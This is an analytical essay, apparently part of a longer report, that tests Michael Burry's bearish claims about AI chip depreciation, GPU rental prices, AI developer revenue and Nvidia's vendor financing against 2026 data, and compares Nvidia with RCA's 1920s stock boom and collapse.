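The result also depends heavily on the rent. Brightman writes that H100 rents fell from nearly $8 an hour in 2024 to below $3 in late 2025 and below $1 in early 2026. But he explains in his endnotes that the figure below $1 comes from the open spot market, where owners rent out spare capacity at short notice. The main index was still between $2 and $3 in December 2025. At October's rent of $2.74 an hour, with the running costs from the earlier example, the fourth-year loss becomes a profit of about $1,100.

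The second-year profit of $36,000 looks too high. The two percentages imply a purchase price of roughly $32,500. To make that profit after depreciation and the capital charge, the owner would have to rent the chip out for at least $8.50 an hour even if it cost nothing to run, which is above the peak Brightman gives. If the profit figure is right, the H100 earned back more than its price in one year, and a $4,400 loss two years later hardly makes it a bad purchase.

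Brightman also uses the three-year life to estimate that only about $215 billion of the hyperscalers' projected $650 billion in 2026 capex adds to their capital, and that the rest replaces lost value. He seems to apply the three-year life to the full $650 billion, including buildings and power equipment, which last much longer. His replacement share is therefore probably too high, even if the chips do last only three years.

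### What old chips rent for

Rental prices are the most direct evidence of how long a chip keeps earning money, because they show what customers will pay for an old chip when newer ones are available. These prices mostly rose in 2026.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* has the most useful data on rental prices. Each month, the research firm surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers of computing power about one-year contracts, which cover much more of the market than spot rentals do. The price of an H100 on these contracts rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. Most people in the industry had expected it to fall as Blackwell chips, which are cheaper to run, arrived.

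Silicon Data, which tracks daily rental rates, put the H100's rate at $2.64 in late May, according to *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, a guide to its figures. The company's founder, Carmen Li, said in an interview quoted by Duprey that older chips were holding their value better than expected and that some were getting more expensive. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) gives one marketplace's list prices for the A100, which is a generation older than the H100.

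| Date | Chip | Dollars per hour | Kind of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | H100 | 1.70 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | H100 | 2.35 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| Late May 2026 | H100 | 2.64 | Silicon Data index | *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index* |
| Late May 2026 | H100 | 2.63 | Ornn index | *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index* |
| Early August 2026 | H100 | 2.69 | Ornn index | 정 |
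| 7 September 2026 | H100 | 3.28 | Ornn index | 정 |
| 7 September 2026 | H200 | 4.56 | Ornn index | 정 |
| 7 September 2026 | B200 | 6.75 | Ornn index | 정 |
| 8 October 2026 | A100 | 1.35–1.38 | List price | Mills |
| 16 October 2026 | H100 | 2.74 | Completed rentals | EconoTimes |
| 12–18 October 2026 | H100 | 3.53 | Median advertised price | EconoTimes |
| 20 October 2026 | B200 | 8.77 | Ornn index | Tunguz |

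Rental prices are safe to compare only within one series. In October, for example, advertised prices were 29% above those in completed rentals. Ornn's index is also volatile. It spiked to about $3.20 for the H100 in the spring and then fell back almost exactly to Silicon Data's figure, so the index's 22% rise in the month to September is weak evidence of a lasting change.

Contract renewals are less likely to reflect a temporary spike. SemiAnalysis reports that customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, and that some had renewed through 2028. By then, those chips will have been earning rent for roughly five to six years, close to the useful life the hyperscalers assume.

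The A100 is an even better test because it is older. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that A100 rents rose 20% between March and September 2026. The share of listed A100s that customers were renting rose from 74% to 90%, even though providers listed 13% more of them.

The paper suggests that open models may be one reason A100 rents rose. Some recent open models are sparse, meaning that they use only a small part of the network for each word they produce. On one such model, at full use, renting an A100 cost 12 cents per million tokens (pieces of words) of output, against 27 cents for an H100. An old chip doesn't have to be as fast as a new one if its rent is low enough. The two figures come from different set-ups, though, and Ornn doesn't claim to have shown that open models caused the rise in rents.

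Resale prices also suggest that the A100 has aged slowly. *DumpsterCluster* found from eBay listings that by March 2026 the A100 had lost 84% of its May 2020 release price. A company using a six-year straight-line schedule from the release date would have written off about 97% by then, which is more than the market price had fallen. The V100 had lost 99.4% after almost eight years, and the paper finds that the loss speeds up as chips age. This is one of the few attempts to measure the depreciation of AI chips directly, but it covers only two models, and sellers may not get the prices they list.

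*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) accepts that AI hardware may have a short life but argues that this matters less than it seems because new data centers typically earn back their cost in "only a few quarters" and owners can move older chips to easier work. That payback period is optimistic at most of the rents in the table. A new H100 rented at $2.74 an hour and used 90% of the time would take about two years to recover $32,500. A B200 at October's rent of $8.77 an hour would take about five quarters to pay back.

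Nearly everyone supplying this evidence has a commercial interest in it. Ornn and Silicon Data sell price data. SemiAnalysis sells research to investors and helps AI companies find chips to rent, and it argues that high rents justify longer useful lives for chips. Mills writes for a company that rents out GPUs. These interests don't make the prices false, and the separate sources broadly agree that rents have risen.

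Nvidia has the largest interest in persuading people that AI chips keep earning money. Colette Kress, then its finance chief, told investors in August that "NVIDIA Compute is fully utilized across every cloud we serve." The company needs lenders to believe this demand will last, because it now guarantees some customers' data center payments. It says its own risk is limited because its chips are "fungible and durable" and other customers can take them over. On the same call, it told buyers that its next system was 30 times better per megawatt. If most kinds of work saw that gain, it would be hard for last year's chips to stay durable once the new ones were plentiful.

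### Burry's answer: use is not value

Burry's reply to evidence of this kind is that "just because something is used does not mean it is profitable," as quoted by dshr. He compared old chips to the old planes that airlines keep for the Thanksgiving and Christmas rush, which make very little money even when full.

He is right that Nvidia's statement about utilization proves little. A provider can keep any chip in use by charging almost nothing for it, and Kress's sentence doesn't separate old chips from new ones. Spot prices can also mislead. Tunguz, an investor, compares the B200's spot price of $8.77 an hour with SpaceX's prices for its computing power. SpaceX's share prospectus implies it had negotiated $5.27 an hour, and a later filing implies it actually received $2.44. The SpaceX figures may cover a different mix of chips, but an owner can't count on collecting the spot price for every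 hour.

But in 2026 old chips were both busy and profitable to keep. Customers rented an average of 80% of the listed A100s between March and September, and H100s earned about four times their running cost for each hour rented. If these chips were like the holiday planes, they would have sat idle for much of the year and rented for little more than their running costs.

The plane example also fits Burry's accounting argument poorly. A plane that makes only a small profit still benefits its owner, so the accounting rules allow a depreciation schedule that includes its low-profit years. Low earnings late in a chip's life are a reason to charge more depreciation early, not to shorten the schedule.

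Burry's best defense is that old chips earned money in 2026 only because customers couldn't get enough new ones. dshr makes this argument and says the old chips' value "will vanish" when supply catches up. This has happened before, at least in part. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, described how an earlier H100 shortage turned into a glut, with rents falling from $8 an hour to $2 as customers resold reserved capacity and fewer companies set out to build new models.

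Some details of the 2026 boom fit this view. B200 rents roughly doubled in six months, so both old and new chips were in short supply. SemiAnalysis says a jump in memory prices made new servers so expensive that some operators delayed or dropped their plans, which limited supply and raised rents for the chips already running.

On the other hand, a lot of new supply has already arrived without bringing rents down. Nvidia expected the neoclouds to grow from about 3 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 to 8 gigawatts at the end of 2026. The bigger test is starting now, as many of the first Vera Rubin systems will only now be going into service. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). In August, Nvidia expected supply to stay short at least until its 2028 financial year ends,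 in January 2028. If it is right, chips bought in 2023 will have earned good rents for more than four years, longer than Burry's estimate of two or three. He could still be right about chips bought in 2026 at much higher prices, because they may have only a year or two before the shortage ends.

Four kinds of data would help to tell a temporary shortage from a long economic life.

- **The gap between old and new chips.** A shortage raises all rents, but obsolescence makes old chips cheaper relative to new ones. Tunguz reads a widening gap between B200 and H200 rents in the spring of 2026 as a sign of depreciation. The gap was $1.80 then and $2.19 on 7 September. B200 rents rose another 30% by 20 October, while completed H100 rentals rose only 4.6% in the 30 days to 16 October. Old chips may therefore be aging faster than their rising rents suggest.
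- **Rents after the shortage.** Once B200 rents and occupancy start to fall, H100 rents will either settle well above running costs or drop toward them. The H100 in the example stops paying its way at about 73 cents an hour if customers rent it 90% of the time, and at $1.10 if they rent it 60% of the time.
- **Retirement records.** The equipment lists that Raymond Gillis asked the SEC to require would show how many AI chips from each year are still running.
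- **Long contracts.** A customer who signs for five years is betting on what the chip will be worth after the shortage. Ornn estimates that in the fourth and fifth years of such a contract an H100 will rent for 47% of its current one-month price, and a B200 for only 31%. At September's prices, that is about $1.54 and $2.09 an hour, enough to cover running costs in both cases. But these are analysts' estimates, not offers that anyone has to honor. Signed contracts at similar prices would be much stronger evidence against Burry.

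## Who buys the computing power, and whether the demand will last

Chip rents will stay high only if renters can keep paying them. Much of the money comes from the people and businesses that use AI. They pay developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent computing power from cloud companies, which buy many of their chips from Nvidia. The table shows the latest quarter for one or two companies at each step.

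| Business | Revenue ($bn) | Change in a year | Operating profit or loss ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10 | almost tripled | −10.9 |
| Anthropic | 17.0 | up about twelvefold | −0.6 |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | +103% | +11.1 |
| Nvidia's data center sales | 107.6 | +110% | +77.5 (whole company) |

The OpenAI figures come from Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, the cloud figures from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and the chip figures from Nvidia. OpenAI's loss is adjusted to leave out some costs. Anthropic's loss includes $2 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations, and by its own adjusted measure it made a profit equal to 15% of revenue, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

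Of the other two big clouds, Amazon's AWS had revenue of $33 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and Microsoft's Azure passed $75 billion in the year to June 2025. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon now expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would nearly double it over those two years.

Most of the paying users are businesses. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that pay by usage. OpenAI now also gets most of its revenue from businesses, and in August its advertising was on course to bring in only about $1 billion a year, according to Landymore (2026), *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*.

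### Counting the same dollar twice

Adding up the revenue column would greatly overstate what users pay for AI. Suppose a law firm pays Anthropic $100. Anthropic spends $40 of it on computing power from Amazon, and Amazon spends $30 of that on Nvidia chips. The three companies report $170 of revenue between them, but the law firm spent only $100.

Some of the money spent on computing power doesn't come from users. OpenAI's revenue of $10 billion and loss of $10.9 billion imply costs of about $21 billion, so its customers covered less than half, and investors and lenders have to cover the rest. When OpenAI uses their money to rent servers, the cloud company reports it as ordinary revenue.

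The two developers' revenue figures aren't directly comparable either. Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. In the autumn, OpenAI put its annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a year) at about $50 billion, a month after giving investors a figure $20 billion higher. Much of the gap seems to come from how partner sales were counted, as Axios reported that the higher figure included them in full.

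### Burry's debate with Clark and Patel

In January 2026, a month before he asked when the spending would end, Burry debated AI in a shared online document with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The writer Patrick McKenzie moderated. The resulting article, *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, has the clearest statement of Burry's doubts about demand.

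He began by saying that somebody has to buy AI, and that total spending in an economy grows by only 2% to 4% a year. He said all the world's business software brings in less than $1 trillion. Nvidia was selling $400 billion of chips while users were buying less than $100 billion of AI products. AI might also shrink the market it enters. If a $50 AI subscription replaces a $500 software license, the customer is better off, but the software industry loses $450 of sales.

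Burry's ratio of four to one is still about right. At the latest quarter's pace, Nvidia sells about $430 billion of data center products a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $108 billion. But the comparison is too harsh, because it sets one year of AI revenue against the full cost of chips that work for several years. Spread over five years, $430 billion of chips costs $86 billion a year. The comparison also leaves out other AI revenue, including any extra advertising that Google and Meta sell because of AI. However, the developers' $108 billion also has to cover staff, buildings and electricity, and buyers still have to recover the cost of chips from earlier years.

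Patel asked whether Burry was committing the "lump of labor" fallacy, the mistaken assumption that there is a fixed amount of work to do. He argued that the big technology companies used to compete for about $400 billion a year in advertising, and could now compete for wages, which come to tens of trillions. Burry replied that new markets do appear, but more slowly than people with a stake in them expect.

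Their disagreement is mostly about what AI replaces. In Burry's example, AI takes over the whole $1 trillion software market at a tenth of the price. It would then earn $100 billion a year, which is roughly what the two developers already take in and can't support capital spending of more than $700 billion a year. But revenue equal to 5% of $20 trillion in wages would be $1 trillion. So the buildout makes sense only if AI does a lot of work that companies now pay people to do, or creates demand that doesn't exist yet.

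McKenzie also asked each of them what would change his mind, which makes it possible to check their views against the rest of 2026.

- **Burry** named AI agents displacing millions of jobs at the biggest companies, or revenue from AI applications reaching $500 billion. The second hasn't happened on the figures for the two leading developers.
- **Patel** said he would be surprised if the AI labs' revenue for 2026 came to less than $40 billion or more than $200 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic took in about $56 billion in the first nine months, and at their current pace they will end the year near $85 billion. This is comfortably within his range.
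- **Clark** said he would be surprised if scaling stopped producing better models.

Burry also argued that either Nvidia's chips last five or six years and people need fewer of them, or they last two or three and the hyperscalers' earnings collapse. This holds only if demand for computing grows slowly. Neither outcome occurred in 2026. Three-year-old chips still rented at good prices, and Nvidia's data center sales doubled because customers wanted the old chips as well as the new ones.

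### Whether the models can reason

Burry acknowledged in January that AI is useful, at least to him. He said he made all his charts and tables with Claude, Anthropic's model, though he still checked the numbers. In July he criticized the technology itself, writing that people had "mistaken the output of artificial intelligence (language) for the engine of it", according to the Miami Herald's *Michael Burry has AI valuation concerns*. He said the engine was reason.

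His argument uses the case of Melville Ballard, who is said to have reasoned deeply before he learned any language. If thinking doesn't need language, Burry argues, then an industry that trains machines on language started in the wrong place. It is now in a "parameter trap", building ever larger models that sound better without reasoning better. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model.)

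The example doesn't support the conclusion. That a person can reason without language doesn't mean a machine trained on language can't learn to reason.

The results since July are much stronger evidence against him. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. Anthropic posted a separate refutation and said that an internal Claude model had found its core without human help. On 2 December Anthropic published a paper by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about transformations of infinite-dimensional spaces. OpenAI's refutation and Claude's December result were both verified by proof-checking software, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before, however fluent the writing is.

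Burry is still right that a bigger model isn't necessarily a better one. Developers have also improved their models by rewarding correct answers in training and by letting models work on a problem for longer before they reply. The proofs don't show how much of the improvement came from these methods rather than from size. This distinction matters less for data center spending, because all of these methods use a lot of computing power.

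How models improve matters for profits, because a more capable model can still lose money on every customer. Patel pointed out in January that if models improve by thinking longer, each answer costs more to produce. Fitzgerald quotes Meta telling analysts in October that its Muse models were "very compute-intensive to run" and would become profitable only after large gains in efficiency and sales.

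### The department store's escalator

Burry answers people who say that AI works with the story of Hochschild-Kohn, Buffett's department store. He didn't name the store in the January debate, but said that when the shop across the street put in an escalator, Buffett's had to put one in too. Neither ended up with higher margins or lower costs than the other.

To use invented numbers, suppose two rival stores each make a profit of $10 million a year, and an escalator costs $2 million a year. The first store to install one takes $3 million of profit from the other, so it makes $11 million and its rival makes $7 million. The rival then installs its own and wins back the $3 million. Both stores now make $8 million, and shoppers use the escalators for free. If either store removed its escalator while the other kept one, its profit would fall to $7 million.

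Patel replied that if AI turns out to matter and nobody in the industry makes great profits, the value goes to the customer, which "sounds great". Burry agreed that in his story only the customer gained. So the two weren't really disagreeing. AI can be useful even if the people who pay for the data centers don't earn enough from it, and Burry often says both are true.

Cloud profits are a good test of the second question, and so far they are evidence against Burry's view. Google Cloud's operating profit rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion in a year, according to Xinhua. Its operating margin rose from about 24% to 36%. If rivals' spending were cancelling out Google's, that margin should have fallen.

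Slow depreciation probably inflates Google Cloud's profit, as Burry might object, but not by enough to hide a loss. Alphabet's depreciation was $8.4 billion in the quarter. Even if it had been double that and the entire increase had been charged to Google Cloud, the business would still have made a profit of $2.7 billion.

He prefers to look at return on invested capital, the yearly profit a company makes on each dollar invested in the business. Google Cloud's quarterly profit rose by $7.5 billion over twelve months, or $30 billion at an annual rate, and Alphabet spent about $160 billion on capex in that time. If all of that spending had been for the cloud, the return would be about 19% a year before tax. This rough figure will fall as depreciation catches up with the spending, but it is still a respectable return.

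Prices for AI models fit his story better. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes part of OpenAI's recovery to aggressive price cuts. Anthropic said lower prices and discounts cost it about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. Its revenue still rose by more than $5 billion because customers used so much more. Its adjusted profit margin fell from 19% to 15%, which Nolan attributes largely to expensive computing power rented on short contracts.

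Burry's story leaves out the companies that make the escalators. Their equivalent in 2026 would be Nvidia, which kept 67% of its revenue as operating profit. Computing power is scarce, so the sellers of chips and cloud capacity are keeping much of the gain that Burry expected to go to customers. The story would fit better after the shortage ends, when cloud providers have spare servers and have to compete on price. The market would also have to stop growing, because the escalator in the story moved shoppers from one store to the other. Google Cloud doubled its revenue in a year when AWS was also growing.

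### A training phase that will not last

Burry said in May that much of the demand for Nvidia's chips came from a training phase that would end. Training means building a new model, while running a finished one for users is called inference.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that training makes up most of its demand for computing power. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion, about 80% of the total, on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). If Anthropic stopped training, spending on serving customers would have to grow fivefold to keep the total the same. That spending grew by 135% over the past year, and at that rate a fivefold increase would take almost two years.

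This is good evidence for the first half of Burry's claim, at least for one large buyer, but it is not evidence that training will stop. A developer that stops training while its rivals continue will soon be selling an outdated model, which is the escalator problem again. If training does stop, it will more likely be because investors refuse to pay for the next model.

Anthropic has also promised to buy far more computing than its customers have promised to pay for. It has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud purchases, including $389.9 billion from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. It owes much of this whether or not it uses the capacity. With other deals, Nolan puts its total commitments at $895.4 billion, about 13 years of revenue at the latest quarter's pace. Most customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and in June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion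 of contracted sales still to deliver.

Anthropic is trying to close the gap by offering discounts to customers who sign for several years. If its revenue keeps growing as it has, it will easily meet its commitments. If growth stalls, it won't be able to pay the cloud companies, which have built data centers partly because of those commitments.

Revenue growth has slowed at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter after rising 144% in the second. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its internal projections (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026)). Two flat months are too few to establish a trend, but they contrast sharply with Nvidia's forecast that its revenue will grow by about 75%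 in its 2028 financial year (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026)).

### How a small slowdown could become a large one

In his May post, Burry named three ways Nvidia's position could be weaker than its sales suggest. Miami Herald's *Michael Burry warns Nvidia's AI demand may be temporary* gives his figures.

Nvidia depends on a few buyers. Burry calculated that if Microsoft alone cut its purchases of Nvidia's chips by 20%, Nvidia's revenue would fall by about 4.2%. This implies that Microsoft accounts for about 21% of Nvidia's revenue. In the latest quarter, that would be $24 billion, more than half of Microsoft's capital spending. That seems high unless Burry also counts chips that other companies buy and rent to Microsoft.

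A 4.2% loss would be minor for a company whose revenue grew 20% in one quarter. The danger is that the big buyers could all cut spending at the same time, since they watch the same AI developers and the same share prices. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's products in the quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If they all cut those purchases by 20%, Nvidia's quarterly revenue would fall by $12 billion, or about 10%.

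Nvidia's data center customers other than the hyperscalers have almost tripled their purchases in a year, to $47.5 billion. The hyperscalers' share of its data center sales has fallen from about 69% to 56%, so Nvidia depends on them less. But many of the newer customers are financially weaker, and some rent their chips to the same few AI developers. Anthropic, for example, rents from the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda as well as from the hyperscalers.

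In the bullwhip effect, orders can swing much more than the demand behind them, and the swing gets larger at each step back along the supply chain. Suppose a cloud company owns 100 chips, all in use, and retires 20 every year.

| Year | Chips users need | Chips the cloud company orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 120 | 50 |
| 3 | 120 | 10 |

In the second year, the company needs 20 chips to replace old ones and 20 more for growth. It orders 50 because chips are scarce and it fears running out. The chipmaker sees orders jump from 20 to 50 and books factory space to make 60. In the third year, users want as much as before, so the company needs only 20 replacements. It already has 10 spare chips, so it orders 10. The chipmaker has lost 80% of its orders and still has to pay for the factory space.

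Nvidia has taken on a great deal of this risk. In May the Miami Herald put its binding commitments to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips, at $119 billion. By October Nvidia's total supply commitments had reached $390 billion, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier. That would cover more than three years of costs at the latest quarter's rate of production, or a little under two if revenue does grow by 75% next year. The commitments are sensible given Nvidia's forecast, but they would be very expensive if it turned out to be badly wrong.

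Customers could be ordering too many chips even while data centers are full. Buyers inflate their orders when chips are scarce, and the excess appears only after the chips are delivered.

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith coined the word **"bezzle"** for embezzlement that nobody has discovered yet. If a bookkeeper steals $1 million, he has the money and his employer still believes it has the money too. Between them they feel they own $2 million, until someone checks the books.

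Burry uses "bezzle" more loosely, for wealth that people believe they hold but that doesn't exist, even if nobody stole it. He says that the bezzle, "once revealed, does not exist". Suppose an insurer lends $1 billion against a stock of AI chips, the borrower can't repay, and the chips would sell for $600 million. If the insurer still lists the loan as a $1 billion asset, the bezzle is $400 million.

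The bezzle idea describes what would follow if Burry is right about depreciation and financing, but it isn't evidence that he is. By definition, nobody can see a bezzle while it lasts, so the idea could be applied to any boom. The way to test it is to check the value of particular assets, such as old chips, and those have held up better than he predicted.

### When Nvidia pays its customers

Vendor financing means that a supplier lends to, invests in or guarantees the companies that buy from it. Carmakers routinely do this. The worry is that the supplier's sales may then depend on its own money.

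Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on Nvidia chips that cost about $2.5 billion to make. Nvidia reports $10 billion of revenue and $7.5 billion of gross profit, and owns $10 billion of the developer's shares, but its cash has fallen by $2.5 billion. If the developer succeeds, Nvidia has made an excellent deal. If it fails, Nvidia has in effect given away chips that cost $2.5 billion to make, and its earlier sales made demand look stronger than it was.

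The best-known case is OpenAI. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. This was a letter of intent, not a binding contract, though many reports treated it as final. In February 2026 Nvidia committed $30 billion to an OpenAI funding round instead, and Huang said the next month that the full $100 billion was unlikely. The $30 billion is about 7% of the revenue Nvidia expects for its current financial year.

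Burry had attacked such "give-and-take" deals in the autumn of 2025, and Nvidia answered him in a memo to analysts that November. According to Carroll, in *'Big Short' investor Michael Burry on why he's short-selling Nvidia stock*, the memo disputed his arithmetic on share buybacks and called Nvidia's business "economically sound". It said that Nvidia's investments were tiny compared with its revenue, and that the companies it backed earned most of their money from outside customers. Burry said he stood by his analysis. "I am not claiming Nvidia is Enron. It is clearly Cisco," he wrote. (The Miami Herald presents the memo as a response to his May post, but Nvidia had sent it six months earlier.)

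The memo's point about outside customers, even if true, doesn't settle who pays for the chips, which is what matters for Nvidia. OpenAI's revenue comes from outside customers but covers less than half of its costs, and part of the money for chips comes from investors, including Nvidia.

The memo's point about size has also become less convincing. Since the memo, Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion for a single campus in Ohio, and Wall Street firms have planned $500 billion of financing for its customers. A guarantee costs Nvidia nothing unless the customer fails, so it can't be compared directly with revenue. But Nvidia would have to pay just when customers were failing and buying fewer chips.

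*Nvidia's SEC probe puts CFO Colette Kress in the spotlight* (Estrada, 2026) cites reports that in the spring of 2026 Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, questioned how the company chose which startups' loans to back and how it valued the guarantees. In November Reuters reported that the SEC was examining Nvidia's accounting. The exact focus is unclear, and an investigation doesn't mean that Nvidia did anything wrong.

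Kathryn Harrigan, a professor at Columbia Business School, told Estrada that Nvidia's support makes it harder to judge how many chips customers would buy without it. Kress told analysts on 17 November that Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective" in its support. If Nvidia does back fewer customers, orders from those it no longer supports may show how much they can buy on their own.

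## The comparison with RCA and the 1920s radio boom

Burry's comparison of Nvidia with RCA is about share prices, so it could hold even if demand for AI is real and the companies he accuses keep honest accounts. His post makes three claims that can be checked against historical records: that RCA's shares fell about 98%, that radio's growth "never slowed for many more decades", and that someone who foresaw this growth would still have lost money.

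### What RCA sold

General Electric and its partners created RCA in 1919 out of the American branch of the Marconi wireless company. They pooled their radio patents in it, which gave it a near-monopoly. Its first business was radio telegraphy, and the engineers' association IEEE (2025) notes that the public's enthusiasm for broadcasting surprised the company.

David Sarnoff, who later ran RCA, proposed a "radio music box" for the living room in 1916, but his bosses at Marconi thought it too fanciful. RCA gave him $2,000 to develop one. He estimated that the company could sell a million sets at $75 each over three years, for $75 million. Actual sales came to $83 million, according to Curbstone Research's *The Radio Group*.

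The whole radio industry grew fast. Taylor's *RCA and the Roaring Twenties* reports that the United States went from 5 radio stations in 1921 to 556 in 1923, and that yearly sales of radio equipment rose from $60 million in 1922 to $843 million in 1929.

By 1929 RCA was in nearly every part of the radio business. The *Annual Report of the Radio Corporation of America for the year 1929* describes a company that sold radios and vacuum tubes, licensed its patents to other manufacturers, broadcast through the NBC network, equipped cinemas for sound and provided radio service to 1,395 American ships. It had just bought Victor, the largest phonograph maker. RCA took in $182.1 million that year and made a profit of $15.9 million. It had never paid a dividend on its common shares, so investors who bought them were counting on future dividends or a higher share price.

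### The share's rise and fall

RCA's shares had a smaller boom before the one in the late 1920s. They rose from about $25 to $78 in two months around the end of 1924, then lost roughly 60% by early 1926, although radio was as popular as ever. That fall didn't end the mania. Goldfarb and Kirsch's *Bubbles and Crashes* puts the price at $43 in January 1926 and $568 in September 1929.

Much of the rise came in 1928, when RCA shares went from $85 to $420, according to the Film Daily Year Book, a film industry directory. On 9 March that year, more than $30 million of the shares changed hands. Curbstone Research notes that traders then considered a stock very easy to trade if $1 million of it changed hands in a day.

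Organized buying helped push RCA's share price up. In a stock pool, a group of investors pooled their money and had a broker trade one company's stock heavily. Outsiders noticed the activity and bought too, and the group sold to them at a higher price. Time's *Business & Finance*, published during the boom, describes the broker Michael Meehan trading RCA for a group of rich investors who had "a sort of corner" in it, meaning they held so many of the available shares that people who had bet on a fall had to buy from them at almost any price. RCA reached $549 early in 1929, and Time later credited Meehan with pulling it up to that price in "the most spectacular pool operations" of the era.

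Many buyers also used borrowed money. Curbstone Research says it was common for investors to hold $5 or $10 of shares for every $1 of their own money. At ten to one, a 10% fall wipes out the investor's stake, and the broker then sells the shares, which pushes the price down further.

In March 1929 RCA split each share into five. The new shares peaked at $114.75 in September, equal to about $574 for a pre-split share. Taylor calls the whole rise 200-fold, and Gairola repeated that figure when reporting Burry's post. But Taylor's own prices start at $5.825 in 1921, which makes the rise about 98-fold.

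The price fell to $26 in the crash that autumn. *The stock market crash*, a book from the time, used RCA as evidence that the market was still sound, because even at its 1929 low the share stood 550% above its 1923 high. The share recovered to $69 in 1930 and then sank to about $2.50 in May 1932, about 90% below its 1929 low.

Burry is right that RCA's stock fell 98%. Taylor gives the low as $2.625 in one place and $2.50 in another, but the fall from $114.75 rounds to 98% either way.

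### Did radio's growth never slow?

The number of people with a radio kept rising through the Depression. By 1940 more than 80% of American households had one, according to IEEE. Radio Today (1939), a trade magazine, counted 6 million sets sold in 1938.

But those 6 million sets sold for $210 million, or $35 each. That is a quarter of the $843 million buyers spent on radio equipment in 1929, although the earlier figure may include more than sets. RCA (1932) told its stockholders that its income had fallen by 44% in two years, to $102.6 million in 1931, and its profit by 95%, to less than $0.8 million. Radio Age, the company's magazine, put RCA's business in 1940 at $128 million, still 30% less than in 1929. Prices in general had also fallen, so the drop in real terms was smaller.

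Growth had slowed even during the boom. Radio Broadcast magazine reported that American radio output in 1927 was worth only 8.4% more than in 1925, and that manufacturers had made 19% fewer tube sets. RCA's great rise began soon afterwards.

Burry's claim therefore holds for radio's audience but not for its sales. He presents RCA as a stock that collapsed while its industry kept growing, but RCA's profits also collapsed, which complicates the comparison.

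### Who lost money on RCA

General Electric bought RCA in 1986 for $66.50 a share. Taylor mentions one more split after 1929, three for one, so a share from September 1929 had become three shares, together worth $199.50. The table shows what different buyers would have had, with prices adjusted to September 1929 shares.

| Bought in | Price | Gain or loss by May 1932 | Value in 1986, as a multiple of the price | Gain per year to 1986 |
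|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | $1.17 | +125% | 171 times | 8.2% |
| January 1926 | $8.60 | −69% | 23 times | 5.3% |
| September 1929 | $114.75 | −98% | 1.7 times | 1.0% |
| May 1932 | $2.63 | | 76 times | 8.3% |

The table leaves out dividends, which would raise every buyer's return, but they added little for people who bought at the peak. RCA paid 20 cents a share on its common stock in 1938. Radio Age reports that the company paid its stockholders $80.2 million from 1940 to 1950. Even if all of that had gone to the roughly 13 million common shares, each share would have received about $6, or 5% of the peak price.

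Goldfarb and Kirsch find that RCA's price, adjusted for dividends, didn't return to its 1929 level until the 1960s. *More Lessons Of History* (Shread, 2001) dates the recovery of the unadjusted price to 1966. Excluding dividends, a buyer at the peak who held until 1986 had 74% more dollars, but consumer prices had risen about sixfold, so the money would buy less than a third as much as the original investment.

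"You would have lost money on RCA" is thus true of people who bought near the peak and either sold within about 35 years or count inflation, but not of RCA's shareholders in general. Someone who bought in 1921 was ahead even at the bottom. But Time wrote in 1937 that RCA had sold for $2.50 in both 1922 and 1932, so someone who bought just a year later would only have broken even.

### Why a growing technology can be a bad investment

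The clearest reason is the price. At the 1929 peak, the market valued RCA's 6.58 million common shares at $755 million. Radio Age later put the company's total earnings from its founding to the end of 1944 at $237 million before federal income tax and $123 million after it. The after-tax total for those 25 years was about a sixth of the peak valuation, so RCA would have had to earn several times more to justify the price.

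Competition is another reason. Cheap radios helped listeners but hurt the companies that made them. Burry makes the same point with his department store's escalator. RCA had the patents, the leading network and a famous brand, but it still couldn't keep radio prices from falling. It also had to move beyond radio, and by the 1960s, Goldfarb and Kirsch write, it was making most of its money from television.

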